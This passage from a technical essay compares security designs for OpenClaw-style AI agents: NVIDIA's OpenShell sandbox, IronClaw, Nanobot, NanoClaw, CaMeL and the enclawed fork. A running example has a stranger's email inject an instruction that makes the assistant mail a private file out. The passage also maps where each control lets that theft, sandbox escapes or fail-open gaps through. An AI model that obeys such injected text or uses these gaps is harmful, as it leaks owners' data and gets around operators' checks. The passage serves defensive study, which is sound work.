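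Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel, lets a process permanently restrict which files it and every program it later starts can access. The policy lists the paths that the agent can only read and those it can also change, and the agent can't access anything else. In NemoClaw, the agent can write to `/sandbox` and `/tmp` and can read system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc`, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. The kernel checks the file that a program actually opens, so a symbolic link that could bypass PRISM's comparison of path names doesn't bypass Landlock.

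The agent's home folder stays writable because OpenClaw needs a place to save its memory and settings. When an operator rebuilds an old sandbox, NVIDIA copies the complete home folder and workspace into the new one. This preserves the owner's data, but it also preserves the stranger's sentence if the assistant in the running example has copied it into its notes.

Seccomp, another kernel feature, limits which system calls a process can make. OpenShell uses it to block calls that an assistant seldom needs and an attacker might use to escape, such as `mount`, which attaches a file system, and `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another. This leaves the agent with fewer parts of the kernel to attack, though it doesn't protect any particular document. Operators can't accidentally turn seccomp off.

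### One request out of the sandbox

When OpenClaw tries to open a web page, the connection reaches NVIDIA's proxy, which identifies the host, the port and the program that made the request. The proxy gets the program's path from the kernel and records a fingerprint of the program file when the program first connects. If someone later replaces the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection. The request also fails unless a policy entry lists the program together with the host and port.

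Some entries also require the proxy to inspect each web request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the programs inside trust it. The proxy can then decrypt a request and read its method, such as GET for fetching data or POST for submitting it, and its path, the part of the address after the host name. A network filter with access only to the encrypted connection cannot read the method or path.

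If the host isn't on the list, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the operator whether to allow it. The terminal shows the host, the port and the program, but not the owner's original request or why the agent is making the connection, so the operator has to judge an unfamiliar host with little context. NVIDIA also carries the current policy forward when it rebuilds or clones a sandbox, so a host approved for one task may remain available long after the task ends.

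Policy Advisor, an optional feature, lets the agent propose a narrow rule after a request fails, but a person must approve the rule from outside the sandbox. This saves the operator some work, but a model that has mistaken the stranger's sentence for an instruction could propose a rule that helps the stranger. The operator needs to judge the destination and the permission regardless of the reason the model gives.

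Calls to the model follow a similar route. For the main hosted providers, OpenClaw sends requests to the provider's usual host name, and OpenShell allows only the methods and paths that the model service needs. For NVIDIA's own service, it allows only two requests, one to list models and one to submit a conversation. OpenClaw holds a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy inserts the key as an approved request leaves. In the earlier design, all model calls went to a special local address, `inference.local`, which OpenShell still uses for custom providers and some local ones.

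This arrangement makes the key difficult to steal. If the stranger's e-mail asked for it, the assistant could send only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. OpenShell can handle other passwords in the same way, and NVIDIA ties each one to particular hosts and paths, so an agent that may contact a host can't necessarily send it a password. However, NVIDIA keeps some credentials inside the sandbox, such as the session credentials for a WhatsApp account that a user connects with a QR code. Hiding a credential also doesn't prevent its misuse, because the agent can still make any permitted request that the credential authorises.

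### A policy for the running example

The policy below would let the assistant read and send mail through an imaginary service. The field names come from NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. NemoClaw would add the connection to the model separately.

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /proc, /dev/urandom]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp, /dev/null]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
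network_policies:
  mail:
    endpoints:
      - host: mail.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/v1/inbox*" }
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/v1/send" }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/openclaw
```

The table applies it to the theft. The private file is in `/sandbox`, where the owner put it for an earlier task.

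| Step | Effect of the policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fetches the morning's mail | Permits it | The GET rule covers the inbox |
| The model takes the stranger's sentence for an instruction | None | The sentence arrives in the reply to a permitted request |
| The assistant reads the private file | Permits it | Landlock allows access to `/sandbox` |
| It tries to read other files on the owner's computer | Blocks it | Those files are outside the sandbox |
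| It sends the private file to the stranger's server, by web request or shell command | Blocks it and asks the operator | No entry lists that server |
| It mails the private file to the stranger | Permits it | The POST rule covers sending |

The policy blocks two of the three ways to send the file, whatever program the assistant uses, but the theft still succeeds by mail. The policy also keeps the rest of the owner's files out of reach. This may be its most important effect, because an unprotected OpenClaw could have searched the whole home folder.

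Deleting the POST rule would block the mail route too, and the assistant could still summarise the inbox. NemoClaw's set-up screen similarly lets operators limit many of its ready-made service rules to reading. Limiting access to reading is probably the most useful single change for an assistant that only summarises mail, but it doesn't help an owner who also wants the assistant to answer messages.

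The policy tier makes a large difference as well. NVIDIA offers four:

- Restricted starts from the baseline, which covers the model service and a few sites that OpenClaw itself uses.
- Balanced, the default, adds sources of software packages and web search, but no messaging.
- Open adds Outlook, Slack, Telegram and several other services.
- Personal permits connections to almost any address on ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports, without asking.

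On Personal, the assistant could send the file directly to the stranger's server. NVIDIA recommends this tier only for trusted prompts and data, which rules out a mailbox that accepts messages from strangers. Open is less permissive but would give the assistant access to several messaging services it may never need, so adding only the Outlook rules to Balanced is safer. Any allowed service also extends what an agent can reach, because the service may act on other systems or pass data to them.

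### What request rules add, and what they cannot know

A rule that lists only a host applies equally to every use of that host. Request rules can separate reading from writing, or one part of a service from another. NVIDIA also supports rules about parameters in a web address and about operations in GraphQL, a language for querying web services. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services, a rule can allow one named tool and deny another, but it can't yet check a tool's arguments. An operator could therefore forbid a tool that sends mail, but couldn't use an MCP rule to restrict it to known recipients.

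Two omissions in a policy can make these rules ineffective. Without the `protocol` line, the proxy checks the host, port and program but passes the data along without reading it. Without `enforcement: enforce`, it may only record violations, because NVIDIA gives this audit mode as the default. NVIDIA advises starting in audit mode, studying the log and then switching to enforcement. This is sensible because strict rules can break an agent's work, but if the operator forgets to switch, the proxy will log data theft without blocking it.

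OpenShell can also run middleware, extra programs that inspect the body of a request before it leaves. The built-in example detects only one format of API key, so it wouldn't catch a private contract. An organisation could write its own middleware to check each e-mail's recipient and block unknown addresses. That would reproduce the recipient check from the previous section, but a malicious OpenClaw plugin couldn't disable it.

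Even then, the overlay couldn't determine whose instruction led to the message. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send a contract to a new lawyer. The next day, a stranger's e-mail makes it send the same contract to another new address. In both cases, OpenClaw reads the same file and makes a valid request to the same mail service, so neither the system calls nor the form of the request distinguishes them. The difference is in the conversation, where one instruction came from the owner and the other from an e-mail that the owner only wanted summarised.

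A filter on the model traffic could search the conversation for hostile text, but like PRISM's scanner, it could miss a politely worded attack. OpenShell's standard rules for model calls don't include such a filter.

NVIDIA presented OpenShell as an answer to a conflict between safety, capability and autonomy, of which existing approaches could reliably provide only two. OpenShell does ease the conflict for many tasks, such as when a programming agent needs one code repository and one source of packages and can work unattended within a narrow policy. Most of the conflict remains for the mail assistant, which can lose the ability to send, wait for a person to approve messages, or send freely and risk sending something on a stranger's behalf. Even if NVIDIA is right that a compromised agent can't override the limits, the agent can still misuse whatever they allow.

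### Process sandboxes, containers and microVMs

An agent can also try to escape its sandbox and attack the host. The difficulty depends largely on what the sandbox shares with the host.

| Type | What it shares with the host | What an attacker would usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel and the host's files, within the limits that the rules set | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel |
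| Container | The kernel, and any host folders that an operator adds | A flaw in the kernel or container software, or an unsafe setting |
| MicroVM | The physical hardware, through a hypervisor, and any resources that an operator adds | A flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices, or an unsafe setting |

A process sandbox is the lightest of these. It starts an ordinary program on the host and restricts it with features such as Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI's Codex has one built in. Because the program works with the host's real files, the sandbox needs little setup, but a sensitive folder stays exposed if the rules omit it.

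A container gives the agent its own file system, network and list of processes. The agent can't see the host's files unless someone copies or mounts them into the container. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let the agent escape.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent's system calls go to that kernel, and a separate program, the hypervisor, controls access to the hardware. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor. Amazon released Firecracker, an early microVM system for Linux, as open source in 2018, according to a Docker post promoting Docker's own microVM product. The same post describes gVisor, which falls between a container and a microVM. It handles a program's system calls in an ordinary process that acts as a kernel, so fewer of them reach the host's kernel.

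OpenShell combines these methods. Its supervisor applies the process limits inside whichever container or virtual machine the operator chooses. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* explains that OpenShell can detect Docker, Podman and Kubernetes automatically but uses a microVM only if the operator asks for one. NVIDIA's *Installation* also lists a native Windows option, which is in development and not ready for production.

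NVIDIA makes the stronger claim in *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) that container escapes can't bypass Landlock and seccomp. This is partly right, because the limits belong to the process and remain in force if it gets out of its container. But the kernel enforces them, and the container shares that kernel with the host, so an attacker who gains control of the kernel can defeat the container and both limits. An attacker might also trick a program that the agent's limits don't cover, such as the container software, into acting on the host. A microVM gives better protection against a kernel flaw.

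Operators can weaken any of these boundaries. They are most often tempted to do so with a bind mount, which connects a host folder directly to the sandbox. Bind mounts are convenient when an agent needs to work on existing files, but NVIDIA warns that they can cancel out the file policy, and it leaves them off by default for Docker and Podman.

A stronger boundary also would not prevent the theft of the contract. An assistant in a microVM would read the file from its workspace and send it through the permitted mail service, as it would in a container. For an organisation mainly worried about misused mail, the sending rule deserves attention before the choice of virtual machine. A microVM is more useful when the agent runs unfamiliar code or several customers share a host.

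The trusted computing base still includes the host's kernel or hypervisor, the container software, OpenShell's gateway, the supervisor and the proxy. This code is far too large to meet Anderson's standard of complete analysis, and researchers have found flaws in both NemoClaw and OpenShell. But for limits on files and network access, the trusted computing base no longer includes OpenClaw or its plugins, which is a real improvement on an in-process overlay.

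### Fail-open and fail-closed

A sandbox may fail to start because the host has an old kernel, the container lacks a necessary privilege, or the policy contains a mistake. A fail-open system then lets the agent run without some or all of its protection, while a fail-closed system stops the agent or blocks the affected action.

GitLab uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a process sandbox, to contain its automated agent tasks, called flows. If the sandbox failed to start, a flow could still run unprotected. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that stops the flow instead.

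Failing open lets work continue, and a team may prefer an unprotected flow to a stalled project, particularly if the flow handles only public code. But if the agent completes its task without protection, nobody has a reason to read the log, and the organisation goes on believing that a sandbox contains its agents. The mail assistant should stop, because it could expose a private file and can summarise the mail an hour later.

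OpenShell's default Landlock setting, `best_effort`, is fail-open. According to NVIDIA, if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, the sandbox logs a warning and continues without it. The agent can then open any file inside the sandbox that its user account can access, although the container or virtual machine still separates it from the host. If only one listed path is missing, OpenShell skips that path and applies the remaining rules.

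The alternative, `hard_requirement`, stops the sandbox from starting in either case. NVIDIA considers `best_effort` appropriate for most deployments because container images differ and a harmless missing folder would otherwise stop the sandbox from starting. That is reasonable for development. The example policy uses `hard_requirement` because it is meant to protect a private file, and an operator can correct a wrong path before the assistant receives any mail.

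Network rules fail closed by default. If the supervisor receives an invalid new policy, NVIDIA's system blocks new outgoing connections and closes those that relied on the old policy. Operators who value continuity more can keep the last valid policy in force. This is safer than running with no policy, but it can leave a host reachable that the new policy was supposed to remove. Middleware has its own setting for when an inspection program fails, which is also fail-closed by default.

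An organisation can test these settings before relying on them by starting a test agent on a host without Landlock, giving it an invalid network policy, or stopping a middleware program, and seeing whether the agent continues. A test with every component working would not reveal these failures.

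## Replacement runtimes: security built into the loop

A replacement runtime can change parts of the agent loop that an overlay cannot, such as how tools get their permissions and which text reaches the model. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) classified more than 50 OpenClaw derivatives and found that the changes concentrated on security, how agents execute tasks, and where agents run. Among replacement runtimes, IronClaw limits what each tool can do, Nanobot keeps the core program small, and NanoClaw gives each agent its own container.

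### IronClaw: permissions for each tool

NEAR AI wrote IronClaw in Rust, a language that prevents common memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. Pirch and colleagues recommend memory-safe languages for code that parses untrusted input or enforces policy. Rust is probably only modestly safer than OpenClaw's TypeScript, which already prevents most of these errors. Rust also doesn't prevent prompt injection, which involves no memory error.

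The way IronClaw runs tools matters more. It compiles them to WebAssembly (WASM), a format for programs that run inside another program, called the host, and can affect the outside world only through functions that the host provides. IronClaw's *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface*, from an early version, lets every tool write log messages and read the clock. Anything else needs one of four permissions:

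- to read files in the agent's workspace
- to make web requests to listed addresses
- to call another tool through an alias
- to check whether a named secret exists.

The interface has no function for writing a file, starting a program or reading the value of a secret. A tool that lacks permission to use a resource cannot reach it any other way, which is close to Anderson's complete mediation, at least for tools of this kind.

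Each tool comes with a file that declares the addresses, credentials and workspace folders it needs, according to IronClaw's *Tool System*. The tool's developer writes this file, so a malicious developer can request too much access. Pirch and colleagues compare such schemes to the permissions on a phone, where people tire of reading requests and approve more than they should. They also call IronClaw's four permissions coarse. For example, a tool allowed to contact the sending address of a mail service can send to any recipient.

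### One tool call through IronClaw

Suppose the assistant in the running example has a WASM mail tool that can contact only the owner's mail service. The model asks it to send a message. IronClaw's *WASM sandbox for untrusted tool execution* and the project's read-me file, NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, describe what happens next:

1. IronClaw starts a fresh copy of the tool, with limits on computing time and memory (10 MB by default). It has already checked the tool's code against a stored fingerprint.
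2. The tool prepares a web request and passes it to the host. The request contains no password.
3. The host compares the address with the tool's list and refuses any address that isn't on it.
4. The host scans the request for secrets that the tool may be trying to smuggle out.
5. The host adds the mail credential and sends the request.
6. The host scans the reply for secrets before the tool receives it.
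7. IronClaw checks the tool's output for signs of prompt injection and wraps it in markers before adding it to the model's context.

The scan in step 4 has to come before the credential goes in, because after that every legitimate request contains a secret.

OpenShell also keeps passwords away from the agent, but its network rules apply to whole programs. If OpenClaw can contact the mail service, so can every tool running in its process. IronClaw can give the mail tool that access and deny it to a weather tool, so a flaw in the weather tool can't expose the mailbox. This is an improvement on both OpenClaw and the OpenShell sandbox around it.

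A stranger can still steal a private file by email. The model reads the file and calls the mail tool with the file's contents and the stranger's address as arguments. The mail service is on the allowlist, and the scanner finds no credentials in a file such as a contract, so the host adds the mail password and sends the message. The mail tool can't contact the stranger's own server, but its limits don't apply to other tools, and in May Pirch and colleagues got IronClaw to fetch an arbitrary web address.

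Therefore, only the check in step 7 applies to the stranger's sentence itself. It relies on patterns, rules that can block or clean suspicious text, and the markers. Patterns can miss a politely worded request, as they can in PRISM. The markers may help by showing the model where outside text begins and ends, but the model still reads that text next to the owner's request and can obey it.

### Tools on external servers

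IronClaw can also use MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The protections described above don't apply to them. According to IronClaw's documentation, these servers run as external processes with full access to the system, manage their own credentials, and may leak data in ways IronClaw can't prevent. The model receives the same kind of description for MCP tools as for sandboxed ones, so the conversation doesn't show which tools run in the sandbox.

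The documentation recommends WASM for anything with sensitive credentials, such as sending e-mail, and MCP where a good server already exists. This is sensible advice, but good servers exist for GitHub, Notion and many databases, while users have to write a WASM tool in Rust. The unprotected option is therefore more convenient. An organisation that connected its mail through an MCP server would lose the protection of the address list, the hidden password and both scans.

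NEAR AI has since narrowed this gap. The May release notes, NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.28.0* (2026), list a shared exit for web traffic from WASM tools and MCP servers. A shared exit can control which server IronClaw contacts, but not what a remote server does with the data it receives. This limit became more important in August, when NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.1.0* (2026) let users register any hosted MCP server.

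These changes belong to a new version of the program. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0* (July 2026) announces a ground-up rebuild of the runtime, storage and extension system. The tool call traced above and the tests by Pirch and colleagues both concern the older code, so neither shows how well the current version performs. Operators can also weaken the new version by using a profile, documented in a later edition of NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, that gives the agent access to the host computer. The user has to confirm this profile explicitly, and IronClaw won't make an agent that uses it available over the network.

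### Nanobot: a core small enough to read

Nanobot is a Python runtime whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, according to Pirch and colleagues. The core does little more than pass messages to the model and run the tool calls it returns. Almost everything else is a tool, and Nanobot's own tools use the same programming interface as third-party tools. One careful reviewer could read the whole core, so Nanobot comes closer than most runtimes to meeting Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse.

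But the core makes up the whole trusted computing base only if the other parts can't undermine it. If Nanobot's developers moved the mail tool out of the core into a separate file but still ran it under the same user account, a flaw in the tool could still let an attacker read the model's API key, alter the agent's memory or overwrite the core itself. To rule this out, a reviewer has to read the mail tool and every other tool and library with the same access. If those came to 20,000 lines, the reviewer would have 26,000 lines to check in total, as many as before the split.

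If the mail tool instead runs as a separate process that can reach only the mail service and use only the mail credential, a flaw in it would expose the mailbox but not the core. The reviewer could then judge the rest of the system without reading the tool. Pirch and colleagues trace this idea to the microkernels of the 1980s, operating systems that moved nonessential functions out of the kernel and into less privileged layers.

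Nanobot has done more to move functions than to remove privileges. Pirch and colleagues found no permissions for individual tools and no network filter. Nanobot has a sandbox, but only for Linux, and its developers leave it off by default so that the program works the same way on Windows and macOS. Pirch and colleagues switched the sandbox on for their tests, and Nanobot resisted attempts to overwrite its code and configuration. The sandbox probably contributed more to this result than Nanobot's low line count did.

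A short loop makes it easier to verify that Nanobot carries out the model's tool calls correctly. This does not prevent the theft in the running example, because the model sends the private file through one of those tool calls.

### NanoClaw: a container for each agent

NanoClaw runs each agent in its own container with its own files. An operator who wants stronger isolation can run NanoClaw inside Docker's microVM sandboxes. An operator could also create several sandboxes with OpenShell, but NanoClaw separates agents by default.

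Running agents in several containers lets an owner separate capabilities that are dangerous in combination. Li, Shu and colleagues describe a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. The assistant in the example has all three. Its owner could give one agent the mailbox and another the private files, so that a stranger's e-mail never reaches an agent that can read the contract. But old e-mails are private data too, and the mail agent could still forward them. The owner would also have to move a file to the mail agent by hand to send it as an attachment.

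Running an agent in a container doesn't fix flaws in the software inside it. In July NanoClaw (2026) announced a partnership with Echo, a company that rebuilds common software without its known flaws. NanoClaw argues that even in a well-isolated agent, a malicious web page can exploit an unpatched browser and a malicious file can exploit a faulty parser. It claims that Echo's version of the agent environment, which users can choose during set-up, cuts the number of known vulnerabilities from thousands to nearly zero. That count comes from the vendors and excludes undiscovered flaws. An attack through the stranger's e-mail doesn't require a software flaw, known or unknown.

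NanoClaw is hard to classify because it wraps another company's agent. It handles incoming messages and starts the containers. Inside each container, Anthropic's Claude Code assembles the context, calls the model and runs the tools. NanoClaw is a replacement for someone who leaves OpenClaw, since different code now runs the loop, but an out-of-process overlay for someone who already uses Claude Code. It can restrict what the container reaches, but it has no more control than NemoClaw over how the agent inside mixes the owner's words with a stranger's.

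### The argument for controlling the loop

All three designs would let the assistant mail the private file to the stranger. They fail for the same reason that a sandbox does, and this reason supplies the strongest argument for replacement:

1. The owner's request and the stranger's text enter one context, and the model can't reliably tell which of them has authority.
2. A layer outside the runtime sees only the resulting action, such as a valid request to send an e-mail.
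3. The same action can be right or wrong depending on whose text led to it.
4. To permit the right ones and block the wrong ones, a system has to separate the two kinds of text, or track their origin, before the model's output becomes an action.
5. Only the program that runs the loop can do this.

The argument matters for actions that an agent must be able to take for its owner but not for a stranger, such as sending e-mail. It does not apply to limits on the environment, which work whatever the cause of an action, as Anthropic points out about credentials kept outside the sandbox.

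Its first premise has good support. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw all put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context, where one tool's output can influence the next call. They compare this to a computer without separate processes. They propose giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit input and output channels. They think this is feasible but saw no attempt at it in the runtimes they studied.

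### CaMeL: the plan comes before the mail

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which creates such a separation outside those runtimes by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the owner's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program. It never receives the tools' output. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.

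For the morning's mail, the privileged model might write something like this (in simplified form):

```python
mails = get_unread_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mails)
show_owner(summary)
```

The program is complete before the mail is opened. The quarantined model may follow the instruction in the stranger's sentence, but it can only produce text for the variable `summary`. It can't add steps that read or send the private file. Control, meaning the choice and order of actions, comes only from the owner's request.

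Fixing the steps in advance isn't enough when a step uses untrusted data. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in the new lawyer's e-mail. The program includes a step that sends the contract, and the quarantined model has to supply the address. Hostile text in the mailbox might make it supply a stranger's address instead. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may see it. When the program calls the mail tool, the interpreter checks the labels of the contract and the address against a security policy, and it can stop the call or ask the owner.

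Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines realistic tasks with attacks meant to make the agent do something harmful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it holds whatever an attacker writes. ClawKeeper and PRISM, by contrast, blocked a measured share of particular attacks, and new attacks may get past them more often. CaMeL's stronger protection is well worth the drop of seven percentage points in completed tasks.

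The guarantee covers only which tools the agent calls and where data flows, not whether the text is accurate. The stranger could still make the summary leave out an urgent message or invent one. The guarantee also holds only as far as the policies are right, and someone has to write them.

AgentDojo results may also overstate how well the design works. A privileged model can plan "summarise my mail" in advance, but many people want an agent like OpenClaw for requests such as "deal with my mail". What the agent should do then depends on what the messages contain, which the planner can't see. The owner could approve each new plan, or limit the agent to responses foreseen in advance. Either would reduce the autonomy that made OpenClaw popular.

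*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks again after each click, so its next step depends on untrusted content. In this design, a trusted planner writes the complete plan first, with branches for the different screens the agent might meet. A hostile web page can't add an action to the plan, but it can imitate an expected screen and steer the agent into the wrong branch, so the system needs further defences. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The loss is much greater than CaMeL's on AgentDojo, which suggests that separation preserves performance mainly when the work is predictable.

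### Could a gateway label the sources instead?

A gateway on the traffic between the runtime and the model can read both the conversation and the tool calls that the model requests, whereas a file sandbox or an ordinary network filter can monitor only the agent's actions. NVIDIA already uses OpenShell to control where this traffic goes. A similar gateway could mark every tool result as untrusted and remove risky tool calls from the model's reply before OpenClaw receives it, without changing OpenClaw's code.

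This objection is serious, and it nearly succeeds for the running example. The gateway would receive the owner's request to summarise the mail, then a tool result with the stranger's message, then a call that sends a file to an unknown address. A cautious rule could block any message to a new address once untrusted text had entered the conversation. But the same rule would block the contract for the new lawyer, because his address also came from an e-mail. Once the model has read everything together, a gateway can't determine which passage led to the call, so it can only treat the whole conversation as suspect.

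The labels also become unreliable over time. If the assistant has copied the stranger's sentence into its notes, the gateway will receive it the next day as part of the system prompt, with nothing linking it to an e-mail. Web requests from other services can also start a run, and their text takes the place of a user's message. The gateway could search for copies of earlier text, but a model that summarises its notes will rarely repeat them word for word. The runtime writes the notes itself, so it could store the label with them.

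A more ambitious gateway could avoid these problems by working like CaMeL. It could send tool results to a quarantined model instead of the planning model, and answer OpenClaw's requests with tool calls from a fixed program. OpenClaw would still run unmodified, but the gateway would choose its steps, which is the essential part of the loop. The gateway would also have to replace OpenClaw's memory and skills, since the planning model couldn't trust unlabeled text from either.

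Separating control from data requires deciding what the planning model reads and which of its outputs become actions. A replacement runtime is the most direct way to do this, and it has the best information for keeping labels accurate. An overlay on the model traffic can provide part of the same protection, but it blocks more legitimate work.

### What the shipped replacements do with this control

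The more damaging objection is that IronClaw and Nanobot, which both control their loops, still gave the model one shared context in May 2026. NanoClaw leaves the context to Claude Code. Someone who moved from OpenClaw to IronClaw that month would have gained better limits on tools, but not the separation that replacement is supposed to provide.

IronClaw's developers may be moving in that direction. NEAR AI's May release notes list a policy engine with trust classes and a safety policy for writing to the prompt. Each gets only one line, too little to show whether the mail's text still reaches the model that chooses the tools. CaMeL is a research system and lacks the messaging channels, skills and lasting memory that an OpenClaw user would expect from a replacement.

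Before moving to a replacement runtime, an organisation can test whether it keeps untrusted text separate from the choice of tools. It can send the agent an e-mail containing a harmless instruction, such as a request to create an empty file, and then ask the agent to summarise the e-mail. If the file appears, text from the e-mail can control the agent's actions. If it doesn't, the model may only have ignored the instruction this time, so the organisation should also ask the developers which component enforces the separation. If they mention only filters, markers or a better model, an overlay could provide the same protection.

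## Designs between the two: forks, upstream changes and built-in sandboxes

NemoClaw is clearly an overlay, and IronClaw is clearly a replacement. It is harder to classify a modified copy of OpenClaw, a hardened platform from the OpenClaw project itself, or agents such as Codex that come with their maker's own sandbox.

### A fork that leaves most of the loop alone

enclawed-oss is an open-source hard fork of OpenClaw for regulated organisations such as banks, hospitals and defence contractors. Its developer, Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, gives three reasons why settings and plugins can't do the job:

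- Operators can reverse a setting, and an upgrade can accidentally enable something they had switched off.
- OpenClaw doesn't verify plugins' signatures, so a security plugin arrives by the same unverified route as the plugins it should check.
- OpenClaw's maintainers can't impose strict defaults without breaking thousands of existing installations.

The best reason to fork OpenClaw is that a plugin has no control over code loaded before it. enclawed-oss starts its protection at the top of OpenClaw's start-up file, before any plugin loads. It replaces JavaScript's usual functions for opening network connections with versions that check a list of permitted hosts.

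The fork has two settings, which Metere calls flavours. The open flavour mostly warns. The enclaved flavour refuses unlisted hosts and extensions without a valid signature, and it locks the network functions so that a later plugin can't swap them back.

Metere's fork of OpenClaw adds only 82 lines to existing files, plus about 4,000 lines of new code alongside them. The four files it changes handle start-up, logging and the validation of channels and model providers. The agent loop is therefore almost entirely OpenClaw's, and the protection works like an in-process overlay that loads unusually early. For maintenance, however, the fork is a replacement, because users install Metere's copy and depend on Metere to bring over OpenClaw's fixes.

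The fork also shares a weakness with in-process overlays. Metere acknowledges that the network guard doesn't cover separate programs the agent starts or plugin code that calls the operating system directly. In the running example, the guard could stop OpenClaw's own web request to the stranger's server but not a shell command that sends the same file. Metere tells operators with strict requirements to add network controls in the kernel. OpenShell provides these controls, so a careful user of the fork may still need an overlay around it.

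### Comparing actions with records

The fork's most distinctive feature is a check on its own audit log. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) defines the check with two lists. *D* contains the changes that the agent actually made, and *S* contains the actions that the audit log records as successful and irreversible. Each entry pairs a kind of action with its target, such as "mail, owner". Two messages to the same address count as two entries, but the order, timing and content of the actions don't matter.

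If the lists are equal, the check passes. If they differ, the difference indicates one of four failure modes. Suppose the assistant has to mail the morning's summary to its owner and save some notes:

| What happened (*D*) | Successful actions on record (*S*) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail to owner | Mail to owner | Match |
| Mail to owner, mail to stranger | Mail to owner | Gate bypass: an action has no record |
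| Nothing | Mail to owner | Audit forgery: a record has no action |
| Mail to stranger | Mail to owner | Wrong target: each list has an entry that the other lacks |
| Half of the notes saved | Nothing, because the record marks the action as failed | Silent failure, which looks like a gate bypass |
| Mail to owner, mail to stranger | Mail to owner, mail to stranger | Match |

The last row shows the theft from the running example, with the message to the stranger correctly recorded. The lists match, so the check raises no alarm. An accurate record would help an investigator, but it doesn't show whether the owner wanted the action.

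The check also needs a reliable source for *D*. If one program reports both the actions and the records, an attacker who controls that program can keep the lists consistent. A delivery log from the mail provider would be better evidence of what the assistant sent.

### Is OpenClaw "architecturally obsolete"?

In May 2026 Metere compared OpenClaw with enclawed-oss and a proprietary version of the fork on 1,600 short messages. Each failure mode was tested with 200 attacks and 200 harmless messages, split equally between the chat services Discord and Telegram. OpenClaw caught none of the attacks, while both versions of the fork caught all of them and blocked no harmless messages.

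Metere concludes that OpenClaw is "architecturally obsolete". By Metere's definition, a runtime is obsolete when an alternative catches failures that it misses completely, its current users can easily adopt that alternative, and its source code lacks every component needed to detect those failures. To check the last condition, Metere searched 14,419 OpenClaw source files for the names of the fork's functions, then read the documentation for equivalents under other names, and found neither.

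The test was much narrower than this conclusion suggests. For OpenClaw, Metere's test program ran the command that sends a chat message, in a mode that stops just before the network connection, without running an agent loop. OpenClaw prepared every message as instructed, and each attack message counted as a miss. For the fork, the test program called the checking functions directly.

Only the audit-forgery category compared actions with records, and there the test program wrote the false records itself. The other three categories tested text filters:

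- The gate-bypass messages contained typical prompt-injection phrases.
- The silent-failure messages contained text shaped like a password, key or card number.
- The wrong-target messages contained an e-mail address and a phone number.

A phone number in a message doesn't show that an action reached the wrong target. OpenClaw's score does reveal a gap, because its send command will pass on even a recognisable API key. But the score provides little evidence about mismatches between actions and records.

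Metere generated these attacks from the filters' own patterns and accepts that a perfect score shows only that the filters cover those patterns. Metere therefore ran a further test on messages from ten language models, although only four to six models produced enough usable attacks in each category. Recall was again 1.000. But Metere counted a message as an attack only if the fork had blocked it or it matched a broader set of patterns, so the recall figure could leave out attacks in an unfamiliar form.

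The effect became visible when Metere added five patterns for secrets and ran the test again. The fork blocked 61 in 100 messages from Llama 3.1 8B, up from 38, but recall was 1.000 both times. Metere describes the difference as gaps in coverage, not missed attacks, and some of the new patterns match only short, fake keys. Even so, recall can't show how many attacks the filter misses if it stays perfect while the filter improves this much.

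The failure modes are also defined in a way that favours the fork. Metere writes that a runtime can detect them only if it has an audit log, a list of real changes and a program that compares the two. OpenClaw lacked that combination, so it could not have passed. The study excludes data theft that involves only reading, attacks that depend on precise timing, and operators who help the attacker. It leaves for future work theft that rephrases the data and indirect injection through tool results that no filter inspects. The stranger's e-mail may be an injection of this kind, so the study doesn't establish whether the fork would protect the private file.

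The claim that users can switch easily also relies on the open flavour, in which Metere restored the cloud extensions that an earlier version had removed. But the open flavour runs in warn-only mode, and the study tested extension admission in the enclaved flavour. An organisation therefore can't assume it will get every OpenClaw feature and every block at the same time.

### Which components need a fork?

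Metere argues that detection requires seven components together and that no plugin could close the gap. An overlay could nevertheless supply most of them:

| Component | What it does | Could an overlay supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record checker | Compares actions with audit records | Yes, with an independent report of the actions |
| Chained audit log | Reveals later changes to the records | Yes, as PRISM does |
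| Extension gate | Refuses extensions without a signature and declared permissions | Yes from outside, but a plugin can't do it reliably |
| Network guard | Restricts the hosts that the agent can contact | Yes, and OpenShell also covers separate programs |
| Classification policy | Keeps confidential data out of less protected places | Only partly |
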